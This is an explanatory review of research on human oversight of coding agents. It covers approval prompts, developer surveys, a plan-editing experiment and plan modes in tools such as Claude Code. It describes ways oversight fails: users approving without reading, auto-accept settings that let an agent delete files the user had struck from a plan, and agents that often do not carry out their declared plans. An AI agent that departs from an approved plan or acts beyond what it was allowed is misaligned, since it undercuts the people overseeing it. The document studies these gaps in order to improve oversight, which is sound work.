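Each possible cause calls for a different remedy. Fewer prompts would help people who are tired of them, but not people who can't tell what a command does. If people miss dangerous requests because they are rare, making those requests stand out might help, provided the software can recognise them. Anthropic had earlier conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Someone reviewing a single risky change is probably alert and expecting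 trouble, so that advice makes sense if the testers failed because of fatigue or rarity. If they failed because they couldn't read the commands, the advice is good only for people who can read them.

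## How developers say they handle approval requests

Usage logs record which button people pressed, but not whether they read the prompt or why they skipped it. Several studies from 2026 asked developers about this. In the largest survey, most respondents said they often approve at least one kind of action without looking closely, including most of those who said they review the agent's code carefully. However, people judge their own attention poorly. In one experiment, programmers who had missed a defect were usually confident that their code was right.

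### Checking code and checking actions

In code review, the developer reads what the agent has written, usually as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. The code already exists, so the developer can run it, come back to it later or ask a colleague to look. Action approval requires the developer to predict what a command will do before it runs, often in the middle of other work.

Code review gives developers a second chance to notice an action they approved without thinking, but only if the action shows up in the diff. In the repository clean-up, the deletion of `export.py` would show up there, but the deletion of an old branch and the upload would not.

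Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about both kinds of checking. They asked how often respondents approved each of seven types of action without close review. The types included:

- accessing the internet, outside services or connected tools
- reading secrets (such as passwords and access keys) or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or regulated data
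- changing deployment, database or production settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

Of the developers surveyed, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, and 67% among the rest. This gap could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.42, so the careful reviewers' odds of often approving without close review could be less than half those of the others, or about 40% higher.

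The habit is less common for any particular type of action than the "at least one of seven" figure suggests. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for internet access. The same people tended to report the habit for several types. If answers for different types were unrelated, roughly 80% of respondents would have named at least one, even with a share of only 21% for every type.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the action types without scrutiny, including destructive commands and the reading of secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though people who inspect diffs may simply be more careful in general. Only six of the 76 links they tested between review practices and action types were statistically significant. One of the six was in the opposite direction, with developers who consulted documentation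 approving the reading of secrets more freely.

Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely than others to use safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did.

### Knowing about incidents

Of the respondents, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code with passwords written into it. Among that group, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none.

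The link between hearing about incidents and carelessness remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, and for how the researchers had recruited them. They were testing whether heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, a likelier explanation than incidents making people careless. In their logistic regression, the adjustment lowered the odds ratio only from 3.02 to 2.76, with a confidence interval from 1.32 to 5.78. Starting from 43%, an odds ratio of 2.76 implies about 68%.

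The adjustment probably doesn't remove the whole effect of heavy use. Two developers who use an agent every day may face very different numbers of prompts, and the survey did not count prompts. It also did not cover allow rules, so two people who answered "often" may have had quite different requests in mind. Some developers may know about incidents because their own loose habits caused one. People who tend to tick many boxes in a survey would also be more likely to report both loose habits and incidents.

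The comparison group had only 46 people, and everyone answered only once, so the result can't show that awareness is useless. But it is no evidence that warning developers about incidents will be enough.

### Why developers look closely and why they stop

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Some said they look mainly at one part of the request, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

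Most developers in the survey said they check risky or unexpected requests more carefully: 77% said this of requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% of unexpected requests. One interviewee asks the agent to justify a deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete the file by hand.

Surprise helps developers notice a harmful request only when the request looks out of place. A developer who has asked an agent to remove unused code expects deletions, so the request to delete `export.py` would not stand out.

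The interviewees gave several reasons for skipping review:

- **Volume.** One said there was no way to go through all the requests. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives a similar reason for users who turn prompts off: the alternative is hundreds of prompts per session.
- **Familiarity.** A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring".
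- **Deadlines.** A developer with three hours to deliver something described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush.
- **Protection elsewhere.** Some pay less attention when the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its actions can reach.

Even an interviewee who did read the requests called it exhausting.

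These reasons matter for software that learns from past approvals. A developer who clicks "allow" may no longer want a prompt, or may just be tired or running late. The click is the same in either case, so a tool that has recorded twenty approved deletions could wrongly infer that deletions no longer need a prompt. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not by itself count as evidence that the user wants the tool to decide the same way in future.

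That seems right, although the evidence is a handful of interviews, and the study did not measure how many repeated approvals come from fatigue or deadlines. Some repeated approvals surely do express a preference. The interviewee who stopped caring may have concluded, correctly, that those requests were harmless. Asking users whether they want to see such requests again is better than guessing, but a tired user may say no just to get rid of the prompt. What an approval covers also depends on where the user gave it. Someone who lets an agent delete files in a sandbox has not agreed to deletions on a production server.

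### Oversight before and after the agent runs

Developers also supervise agents in ways that involve no prompt. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight work:

| Form | What developers do |
|---|---|
| A priori control | Set limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete |
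| Co-planning | Draft a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces |
| Real-time monitoring | Watch the agent's logs or stated reasoning, and stop it if necessary |
| Post hoc review | Read, test and correct the finished work |

The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work after it finished. They rarely monitored the agent while it ran, which is when permission prompts appear.

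The developers put effort into planning partly so they would have less to check afterwards. When they did review the result, they relied on shortcuts. They treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, though agents often depart from plans, and they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries and explanations for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent and check less in unfamiliar territory, where they were least able to spot mistakes. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

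Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The developers also mostly gave their agents small tasks, so there was little to monitor. One said these tasks took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Agents now often work for much longer. In the 2026 surveys, 57% of respondents in Wu and colleagues' study said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, and 69% in Salerno and colleagues' study said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary.

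Judging by session logs, such interruptions are infrequent. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back in their next message, for example with a correction or a report that something had failed. This is consistent with the surveys, since developers can be ready to interrupt but seldom need to. Most objections came after the agent had finished a turn, which is usually soon enough to fix bad code but too late to stop an upload.

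### Feeling careful and finding defects

Dissanayake and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether people know how well they have checked. In their experiment, 36 programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. The agent edited the file directly, and the programmers then decided whether the result was good enough to hand over, so the experiment tested the review of finished code, not approval prompts.

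After each task, the programmers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they gave a 4 or a 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round. In the second round, after they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out, it was 4.22 against 3.94.

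Confidence also changed little with the difficulty of the defect. In one task, the agent's code wrongly merged gym classes that ran back to back. Only one of 12 programmers fixed it, yet average confidence was 4.08. In another, the code ignored refunds when adding up members' bills. Nine of 12 fixed that defect, and average confidence was 4.50.

The programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative. The sixteen who fixed one hidden defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they had fixed the defect. But the ratings were of little use for comparing programmers. Those who generally gave themselves higher scores did not spend significantly more time on the tasks or run the code significantly more often.

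This is a problem for the comparison between careful code reviewers and everyone else in Wu and colleagues' survey, because people rated their own care. The similar shares of 61% and 67% may mean that care with code does not carry over to approving actions, or that the self-described careful reviewers were not much more careful than the others.

An eye-tracking experiment found a similar gap between what people said and what they did. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026), 32 practitioners reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. They did look at it for longer, by as much as 60% for one complex passage. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length, and shorter jumps would have indicated closer reading. They had therefore made more effort, but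 by this measure they had not read in more detail. The experiment did not measure whether the extra time helped them find faults.

Answers can conflict even within one survey. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read requests carefully. The questions differed, and some respondents may count a glance at the file name as close attention.

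Wu and colleagues also discarded 251 responses that people had completed too quickly. Many probably came from bots or people who only wanted the payment. If some came from real developers in a hurry, the survey excluded people who might also hurry through approvals.

People generally prefer to describe themselves as careful, so an admission of skipping review is more believable than a claim of close attention. The share of developers who skip review is probably higher than the share who admit it in surveys. The logged approval rate for Claude Code doesn't show whether this is so, because it includes requests that people read and rightly approved.

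### When a light review is reasonable

Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit, not as a mistake, because it can be sensible for familiar or low-risk actions. A simple calculation shows when. Let *t* be the time it takes to read a request properly, *h* the chance that the request is harmful, *d* the amount by which proper reading raises the chance of blocking a harmful request, and *L* the loss if a harmful action runs, measured in working time. Reading is worth the time if

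*h* × *d* × *L* > *t*

Suppose reading a request takes ten seconds, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and reading raises the chance of blocking a harmful one by 50 percentage points. Reading is then worthwhile if a harmful action would set the developer back more than 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. A deleted file that version control can restore in a minute falls far below that threshold, while a lost production database is far above it. If the developer barely understands the commands and reading adds only five points, the threshold rises to about 56 hours, which makes skipping the prompt easier to justify but doesn't make the action any safer to approve.

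Developers say they generally take more care with riskier requests. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Wu and colleagues' respondents were least likely to approve a request without scrutiny when it involved reading secrets.

Other answers fit the calculation badly. One in five respondents often let an agent read secrets without close review. Even read-only access is risky if the agent can also reach the internet, because it could send a password to someone else. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven action types. Their employers may have other protections, but higher stakes should normally lead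 to closer review.

Personal habit may explain part of this. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work accounted for only 2%.

The calculation also assumes that the person who spends the ten seconds bears the loss, but it may fall on an employer or a customer. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of 448 developers, respondents accepted less AI autonomy for tasks when they were accountable for the outcome. That accountability may not make them read each prompt more carefully, though. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, and 46% worried about being held responsible for such code.

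## An experiment in which users edited an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans, with 248 participants and six everyday tasks. The participants trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones, even though a plan preview comes before a long series of prompts can tire the user. Being able to edit the plans did not change that.

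### Six tasks and four groups

The participants, recruited online, worked with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out with simulated tools, so it didn't move real money or book real flights.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. Participants either could edit the agent's plan or had to accept it as written. They then either approved each step or let the agent run without them. Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people.

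In the plan editor, users could rewrite any line, add a step, delete a step and everything under it, or split one step into two. One button listed the tools the agent could use, and another reopened the editing instructions from the tutorial.

In the groups with step approval, the agent proposed one action for each top-level step of the plan, such as `create_alarm` with the time and days filled in. The user had three possible responses:

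- "Proceed" ran the action.
- "Feedback" let the user tell the agent in words what to change, and the agent then made a new proposal.
- "Specify Action" let the user pick a tool from a list and fill in the details by hand.

Once the action had run, the user could move on or ask the agent to try the step again. Users could not change the plan after execution had started.

Three of the six tasks began with flawed plans: making a pair of currency trades, making a credit card payment and booking a television repair. The plans for setting alarms, booking flights between London and Amsterdam, and arranging a week in Japan were correct. People in a small pilot study had rated the three tasks with flawed plans as riskier, so participants had most reason to check those plans. They also earned a £0.05 bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

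### A flaw that is hard to see

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Slightly shortened, the agent's plan was:

- 1 Log in to the account
- 2 Conduct foreign exchange transactions
  - 2.1 Buy euros: get the details, buy the amount, confirm the purchase
  - 2.2 Sell US dollars: get the details, check the dollar holdings, sell the amount, confirm the sale

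The plan includes both trades, with the right amounts, and ends each with a confirmation. But this agent turned each top-level step into exactly one action, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped without selling the dollars. To prevent this, the user had to split step 2 so that the sale became step 3.

The tutorial explained the rule of one action per step, but nothing in the plan reminds the reader of it, so someone who reads the plan only for its meaning will find nothing to correct. The new colleague who had never heard of the nightly job was in the same position.

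The other two flaws were similar. The user had given only the last five digits of the credit card number, and the plan had no step for looking up the rest. The repair plan ended with a step to notify the user, although the agent had no tool for that. In the run that He and colleagues print, the agent sent the repair request a second time instead.

### Trust in correct and flawed plans

Calibrated trust means trusting a plan when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. To measure it, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, yes or no. They also rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered every requirement and gave all the necessary details. A participant scored 1 for trusting a plan rated 5 or distrusting a plan rated lower, and 0 otherwise. These are the average scores:

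| Task | Starting plan | No involvement | Step approval only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | Flawed | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Credit card | Flawed | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Television repair | Flawed | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Alarms | Correct | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Flights | Correct | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

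Every group averaged about 0.50 over the six tasks. A person who trusted all or none of the six original plans would also score 0.50, so the average is not very informative. The scores for single tasks are more informative. In the two groups without an editor, everyone judged the same six plans, so each task's score shows how many participants trusted that plan. They trusted about 87% of the correct plans and the same share of the flawed ones.

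In the terms used for approval requests, their catch rate and false-rejection rate were both 13%, which is no better than rejecting plans at random. The catch rate happens to be close to the one in Anthropic's test of Claude Code.

Editing did not improve calibrated trust. The only significant difference was in the alarm task, where people who could edit the plan scored lower. He et al. also report a strong correlation (0.72) between a plan's quality and calibrated trust, and conclude that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good. But this correlation would also appear if people trusted nearly every plan, because they would score well on good plans and badly on flawed ones. The correlation between a plan's quality and whether people trusted it was only 0.06.

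One weakness of the scoring is that it judged answers about the outcome by the plan's rating, and a good plan did not always lead to a good outcome. The flawed credit card plan led to a correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs, even though the paper's appendix describes the missing step as fatal. Most people who trusted that plan were therefore right about the outcome but scored 0. The correct plan for Japan succeeded in only 6% of automatic runs, yet people who trusted it scored 1.

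The currency task avoids this problem because the unedited plan always failed. About 84% of the people who could not edit the plan still trusted it.

Participants judged the currency task better once they had seen the result. In the same two groups, 48% and 44% recognised that the outcome was wrong, whereas only 11% and 20% had distrusted the plan. A missing trade is presumably easier to notice among completed actions than in a plan that mentions both trades, but by then it is too late to prevent an action that the user can't undo.

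### What editing changed

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Even so, average plan quality was slightly lower in the two editing groups (3.6 and 3.7) than for the original plans (3.8).

Editing helped with the currency trades. Average quality rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other, because some people split the second step. The share of correct results rose from zero to 10% and 13%, or about 14 of 121 people. The rest didn't complete both trades, although they had the right tool and had learned the rule.

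The three correct plans all got worse. They started with the highest rating, so any change had to be downwards, and this alone would lower the average. But the credit card and repair plans started at 3.0 and had room to improve, and their ratings also fell slightly.

Editing did the most harm in the alarm task. Among people who could edit the plan but did not approve steps, the plan's average rating fell from 5.0 to 4.3, and the success rate was 75%, compared with 95% when the agent worked alone.

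Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed. Deletions may explain some of the harm, because a step that looks unnecessary to a reader may contain something the agent needs, and the editor had no undo button, but He and colleagues don't trace the harm to particular kinds of edit. They also excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, so the results may slightly understate the harm.

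### What step approval changed

The table gives the share of runs that ended with a correct result:

| Task | No involvement | Step approval only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
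| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Step approval clearly helped only with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the user's request. Almost nobody ended up with the right trip without step approval, and only 22% or 23% did with it. To catch the mistake, users had to compare the itinerary with the task description.

Step approval could not fix the currency trades because it shows the user what the agent is about to do, but not what it will leave out. None of the 64 people who had only step approval completed both trades.

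Of the 124 people with step approval, 114 changed at least one proposed action, so most were not simply clicking "Proceed". They specified an action by hand 445 times and gave written feedback 254 times. The six original plans contained only 19 top-level steps, so habituation probably explains little of what participants missed.

Overall, people who both edited plans and approved steps got 56% of tasks right, compared with 54% when the agent worked alone, and the difference was not significant. The researchers paid this group for ten minutes beyond the planned thirty.

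*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, nevertheless draws on the experiment to firmly advise developers of many critical systems to let the agent plan alone and involve the user during execution. The group that worked this way got 53% of tasks right, one percentage point less than the group with no user involvement. He et al. do say that involving users in execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning, but the evidence for a benefit comes mainly from the trip to Japan.

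### Workload and confidence

Editing plans made the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating. Step approval affected how much effort people reported and how well they thought they had done. One participant mostly left the plans alone because they found planning very hard and the plans "looked fine".

Being able to edit the plan also made participants less confident in it, and approving steps made them less confident in the execution. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since nearly half of all results were wrong, but it did not help participants tell which plans or results to distrust.

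People with more experience using automatic assistants were no better at judging plans and slightly worse at judging results (a correlation of −0.20).

### Good plans with wrong results

A user who correctly approves a good plan can still get a bad result. He et al. found that 235 of the 717 runs with top-rated plans (33%) failed. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right tools but gave one of them a wrong detail, such as the wrong itinerary. In another 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. In the remaining 2.6%, it chose the wrong tool.

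The 33% depends heavily on one task, the trip to Japan. Based on the success rates in the table, that task produced about 108 of the 235 failures in just the two groups without an editor, and probably more than half of them across all four groups. With equally good plans, the agent working alone succeeded 95% of the time with the alarms and 98% with the flights.

### What depends on the old model

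The failure rates depend on GPT-3.5-turbo and on the software around it. An agent in a current product can take as many actions as a step needs, so it would probably make both trades and look up the missing card number. However, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) still describes a gap between agents' plans and their actions.

The participants' difficulty in judging plans depends less on the model. He and colleagues think the flawed plans misled people because they were clear and well organised and covered most of the request. Plans from newer models are likely to look at least as convincing. If they are also correct more often, users will have even less reason to expect a mistake.

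However, the experiment tested judgment on only three flawed plans, and having 248 participants doesn't make up for that. All three flaws concerned how the agent would turn lines of text into tool calls, which most people have little chance of judging. None of the plans contained the kind of mistake users are better placed to notice, such as a wrong date, a wrong amount or the loss of a file they want to keep. The closest case was the itinerary for Japan, which conflicted with the request, and most people missed the conflict too.

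The low stakes may also have mattered, because participants lost at most a few pence when a trade failed and the bank account was not theirs.

### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer agent. The closest later study is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people reviewed plans by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants could not edit the plans, but they wrote feedback on what to improve.

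Their feedback was less accurate when the plan contained an error. This fits the earlier result and is ambiguous in the same way, since a person who never finds fault is wrong only about the flawed plans. In separate interviews with 12 people, only four started with the plan. Five concentrated on the draft, and three consulted the plan only when they needed it.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether asking people questions about the plan would help. In the raw results, people who had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan gave the most accurate feedback, though not significantly more accurate than people who got no questions. But the order of the groups is reversed in the paper's adjusted statistical model, possibly because of a coding mistake. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence on whether the questions help.

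People lower their trust when they notice an error, so the main difficulty is noticing it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read flawed chains of reasoning by AI models. Those who flagged the error reported much less trust, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as when the reasoning was sound.

That difficulty remains with a newer model. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to work with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions included this fact. On its own, the agent used certain variables to make up a substitute for the missing record, then predicted that substitute from the same variables, so its accuracy of over 90% was meaningless.

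Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this mistake. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. Those with more data science expertise more often broke the problem down and examined the agent's output. These professionals reviewed finished work rather than a plan, but they too had to find an error in something that looked complete.

As a possible remedy, He et al. suggest that the agent could first run the plan in a simulation, so that the user can inspect the outcome and decide whether to revise anything before the plan takes effect. The currency task supports this idea, since far more people recognised the failure from the result than from the plan.

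In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a system for robots that do kitchen tasks. GPT-5.1 writes the plan, and the user can edit it and watch a simulated robot carry it out before the real one moves. In a study with 35 people, the system gave users a greater sense of control and made the robot's behaviour more transparent than a version that hid the plan did. However, a greater sense of control doesn't necessarily mean users catch more mistakes. A simulation is also harder to build for an agent that sends emails or buys things on other companies' websites.

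## Plan modes, editable plans and whether agents follow them

Everyone in the 248-person experiment had to work from a plan, whereas users of coding tools can choose to by turning on plan mode. In this mode, the agent can read and investigate but changes nothing until the user accepts its plan. Claude Code, Cursor's code editor and the coding agents from OpenAI, Google, GitHub, JetBrains and xAI all have a plan mode. Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission requests, which may mean that they read plans more closely. But a plan is only a useful preview if the agent follows it, and a September 2026 study found that agents often don't.

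### From request to plan

A Claude Code user enters plan mode with a keyboard shortcut or by starting a request with `/plan`. According to Anthropic, the agent then reads files, runs shell commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but does not edit the source code. Shell commands can also make changes, so by default the model that reviews actions in auto mode reviews the commands the agent runs while planning. If auto mode isn't available, the user gets a permission prompt for every command outside a built-in list of read-only ones. The block on edits lasts until the user accepts the plan, except in terminal sessions where bypass mode is available.

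Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, instead restricts its tools in plan mode. It can search the code and read documentation, but the only files it can write are its own plans (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). xAI's coding agent may also edit only its plan file, but the block does not cover every tool, according to xAI's *Plan Mode*.

Several tools ask the user questions before writing a plan. Gemini CLI can offer a choice of approaches or ask where to find a hidden configuration file. Copilot CLI has a similar tool for confirming assumptions about what a feature should include (GitHub, 2026). In the repository clean-up, an agent might ask whether anything outside the repository uses the scripts. That would remind the developer of the nightly job more reliably than a list of six file names, but this approach works only if the agent asks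 the right question.

The plan is ordinary text. In Cursor's Plan Mode, the user can edit it as a file or change it by chatting with the agent, and can save it with the project for colleagues to see. Claude Code can open the plan in a text editor, and xAI's agent lets the user comment on a single line. Text is easy to change, but the format doesn't require the agent to name the files it will delete.

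### What accepting a plan permits

When the plan is ready, Claude Code normally offers three choices:

- "Yes, and use auto mode" starts the work, with the separate model reviewing actions.
- "Yes, manually approve edits" starts the work, with the user reviewing each edit.
- "No, keep planning" lets the user say what to change.

Both "yes" options set the permission mode for what follows, but neither limits the agent to the steps in the plan. Suppose the developer strikes `export.py` from the list of deletions and accepts the rest. If the developer chose manual approval, a later attempt to delete the file would bring up a prompt. In auto mode, the reviewing model would have to catch it. Anthropic describes that model as blocking actions that go beyond the user's request, so it might allow the deletion, because removing an apparently unused script fits the request to remove unused code even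 though it contradicts the edited plan.

For a user who can't use auto mode, the first option reads "Yes, auto-accept edits" and gives even less protection. That option lets Claude Code run `rm` and other common file commands inside the working folder without asking, so the agent could delete `export.py` without a prompt, minutes after the developer had removed it from the plan. In a session that started with bypass mode enabled, the first option accepts the plan and switches off nearly all further prompts.

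The user thus decides with one keystroke both whether the plan is right and how closely to supervise the work. But a developer may be happy with a plan and still want to see each deletion. Claude Code can force a prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode, but the developer has to set up a rule for this separately.

Users can also accept a plan by accident. Shift+Tab normally switches permission modes, but while a plan is pending, it approves the plan. Anthropic tells users who want to leave plan mode at that point to press Esc first.

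In xAI's agent, users must approve the plan whatever their permission settings, even if they have chosen to approve every action automatically. The automatic setting resumes when planning ends. This seems sensible for people who turned off prompts because there were too many, since it adds only one interruption per plan.

### The 39% rejection rate

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more and push back on them more. The rejection rates confirm the pushback but don't measure how carefully people read the plans.

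A rejection may just be a request for another draft. When a user turns down a plan, the agent keeps planning and invites them to say what to change. A user who asks for one revision on every task and then accepts the revised plan rejects half of all plans, even though every task goes ahead. A rejection rate of 39% could arise even if users eventually accepted a plan for every task, with an average of 0.64 revisions per task.

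A plan also contains many decisions. Suppose users object to any single decision 3% of the time, as they do with permission requests. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one objection to a plan with *n* decisions is

1 − 0.97^*n*

This reaches 39% at about 16 decisions. A six-step plan can easily contain that many, counting the choices of files, names, libraries and tests. The whole gap could therefore appear even if people looked at each decision in a plan no more closely than they look at a command.

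The tasks differ as well. Cursor recommends plan mode for work that touches many files or has unclear requirements, and xAI advises skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes. If Claude Code users do the same, they mostly use plans for tasks that an agent is likely to misunderstand. Many of these users also chose to see a plan, whereas permission prompts appear without the user asking for them.

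Still, the figure is some evidence that users pay attention to plans, because they have to read at least part of a plan to say what should change. The 39% may understate how often users intervene, since they can also edit a plan in a text editor and then accept it. But it is little evidence of whether users read the 61% of plans they accepted, which are the ones agents carry out.

The evidence lacks a catch rate for plans, meaning the share of harmful steps that users notice. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts but reports no similar test for plans. Participants in the 248-person experiment edited plans readily but still trusted flawed ones about as often as correct ones, so users can object often and still miss errors. A useful test would add a harmful step, such as an extra file in a list of deletions, to a random half of plans and record what users objected to. Rejecting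 a plan would count as a catch only if the user objected to the harmful step rather than to something else, such as the choice of library.

### Two systems that keep the plan in use

In most plan modes, the user accepts the plan once, before the agent carries it out. Researchers have built systems in which the user and the agent keep working with the plan after that.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source agent from Microsoft Research that browses the web, runs code and handles files. A lead agent called the Orchestrator writes the plan and assigns the work to specialised agents or to the user. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks a question. It then shows the plan as a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit directly or change by sending a message. No step runs until the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept".

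The agent works from the same list that the user sees. Mozannar and colleagues note that a plan written as a Python program could express more but would be harder for users to understand. They expect shared planning to clear up ambiguous requests and use what the user already knows. In their example, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it and corrects the plan. People have a good chance of finding a fault like this because, unlike the flaws in the 248-person experiment, it depends on a fact about the world.

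While the agent works, a progress bar shows which steps it has completed. The user can pause the agent, change the remaining steps, or take over the browser. The agent can also interrupt the user to ask for information or, through "action guards", for approval of high-stakes actions, even after the user has accepted the plan. For instance, when an employee has the agent book a shuttle to work, the agent stops to ask for payment details and for approval of the booking.

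The other reason is that the agent needs help. The Orchestrator is given a short description of when it may hand something to the user, which Mozannar and colleagues worded so that it asks only after the other agents have failed. They chose this wording through informal testing. They say there is nothing to optimise it against, because there is no reliable record of when an interruption would have been right.

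Magentic-UI was evaluated on standard benchmarks without a user, with simulated users, in qualitative studies with real users, and in safety tests. Benchmarks and simulated users can show how well the agent works alone and whether outside help improves its results, but not whether a person would notice a bad step in the plan.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cocoa* that strictly separating planning from execution leads to poor results, because people often need to change a plan after seeing what the first steps produce. Their system for scientific researchers puts the plan in a document, where the user can edit steps, add new ones, and assign each to the agent or to themselves. It works like a computational notebook, in which a data scientist runs one block of code, looks at the output and decides what to do next.

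In one example, a researcher wants a summary of methods for collecting feedback from people. The agent finds papers, and the researcher can add any it missed before later steps use them. The later steps of such a plan are provisional, and the user can judge each one with the earlier results on screen. That should make some mistakes easier to see, just as seeing the result made it easier to notice the missing currency trade.

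Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa in a laboratory study. Compared with a chat assistant, it gave them more control over the agent and was no harder to use. They often moved back and forth between planning and running steps. Another seven used it in their own research for a week and found splitting the steps with the agent valuable. Both groups were small, and having more control doesn't necessarily mean they caught more mistakes.

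Assigning a step to oneself still gives more control than approving it. In the repository clean-up, the developer could let the agent find the unused files but keep the deletions. The developer would then not have to rely on the agent's request being clear or complete, but would still have to remember the nightly job. Cocoa's users were also experts working on their own projects.

### How often agents keep to their plans

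*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tests agents built on three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each agent wrote a plan, then received it as text while working one action at a time in the usual loop. The plan was therefore advisory, like an accepted plan that the harness does not enforce.

The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld has household chores in a simulated home that the agent controls through text, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web and WebArena consist of tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified of real software bugs. A program then compared each plan with the agent's actions. The agent could do other things in between, but it had to complete every step that the program could check, in the planned order. These are the shares of runs that passed:

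| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 24% | 22% |
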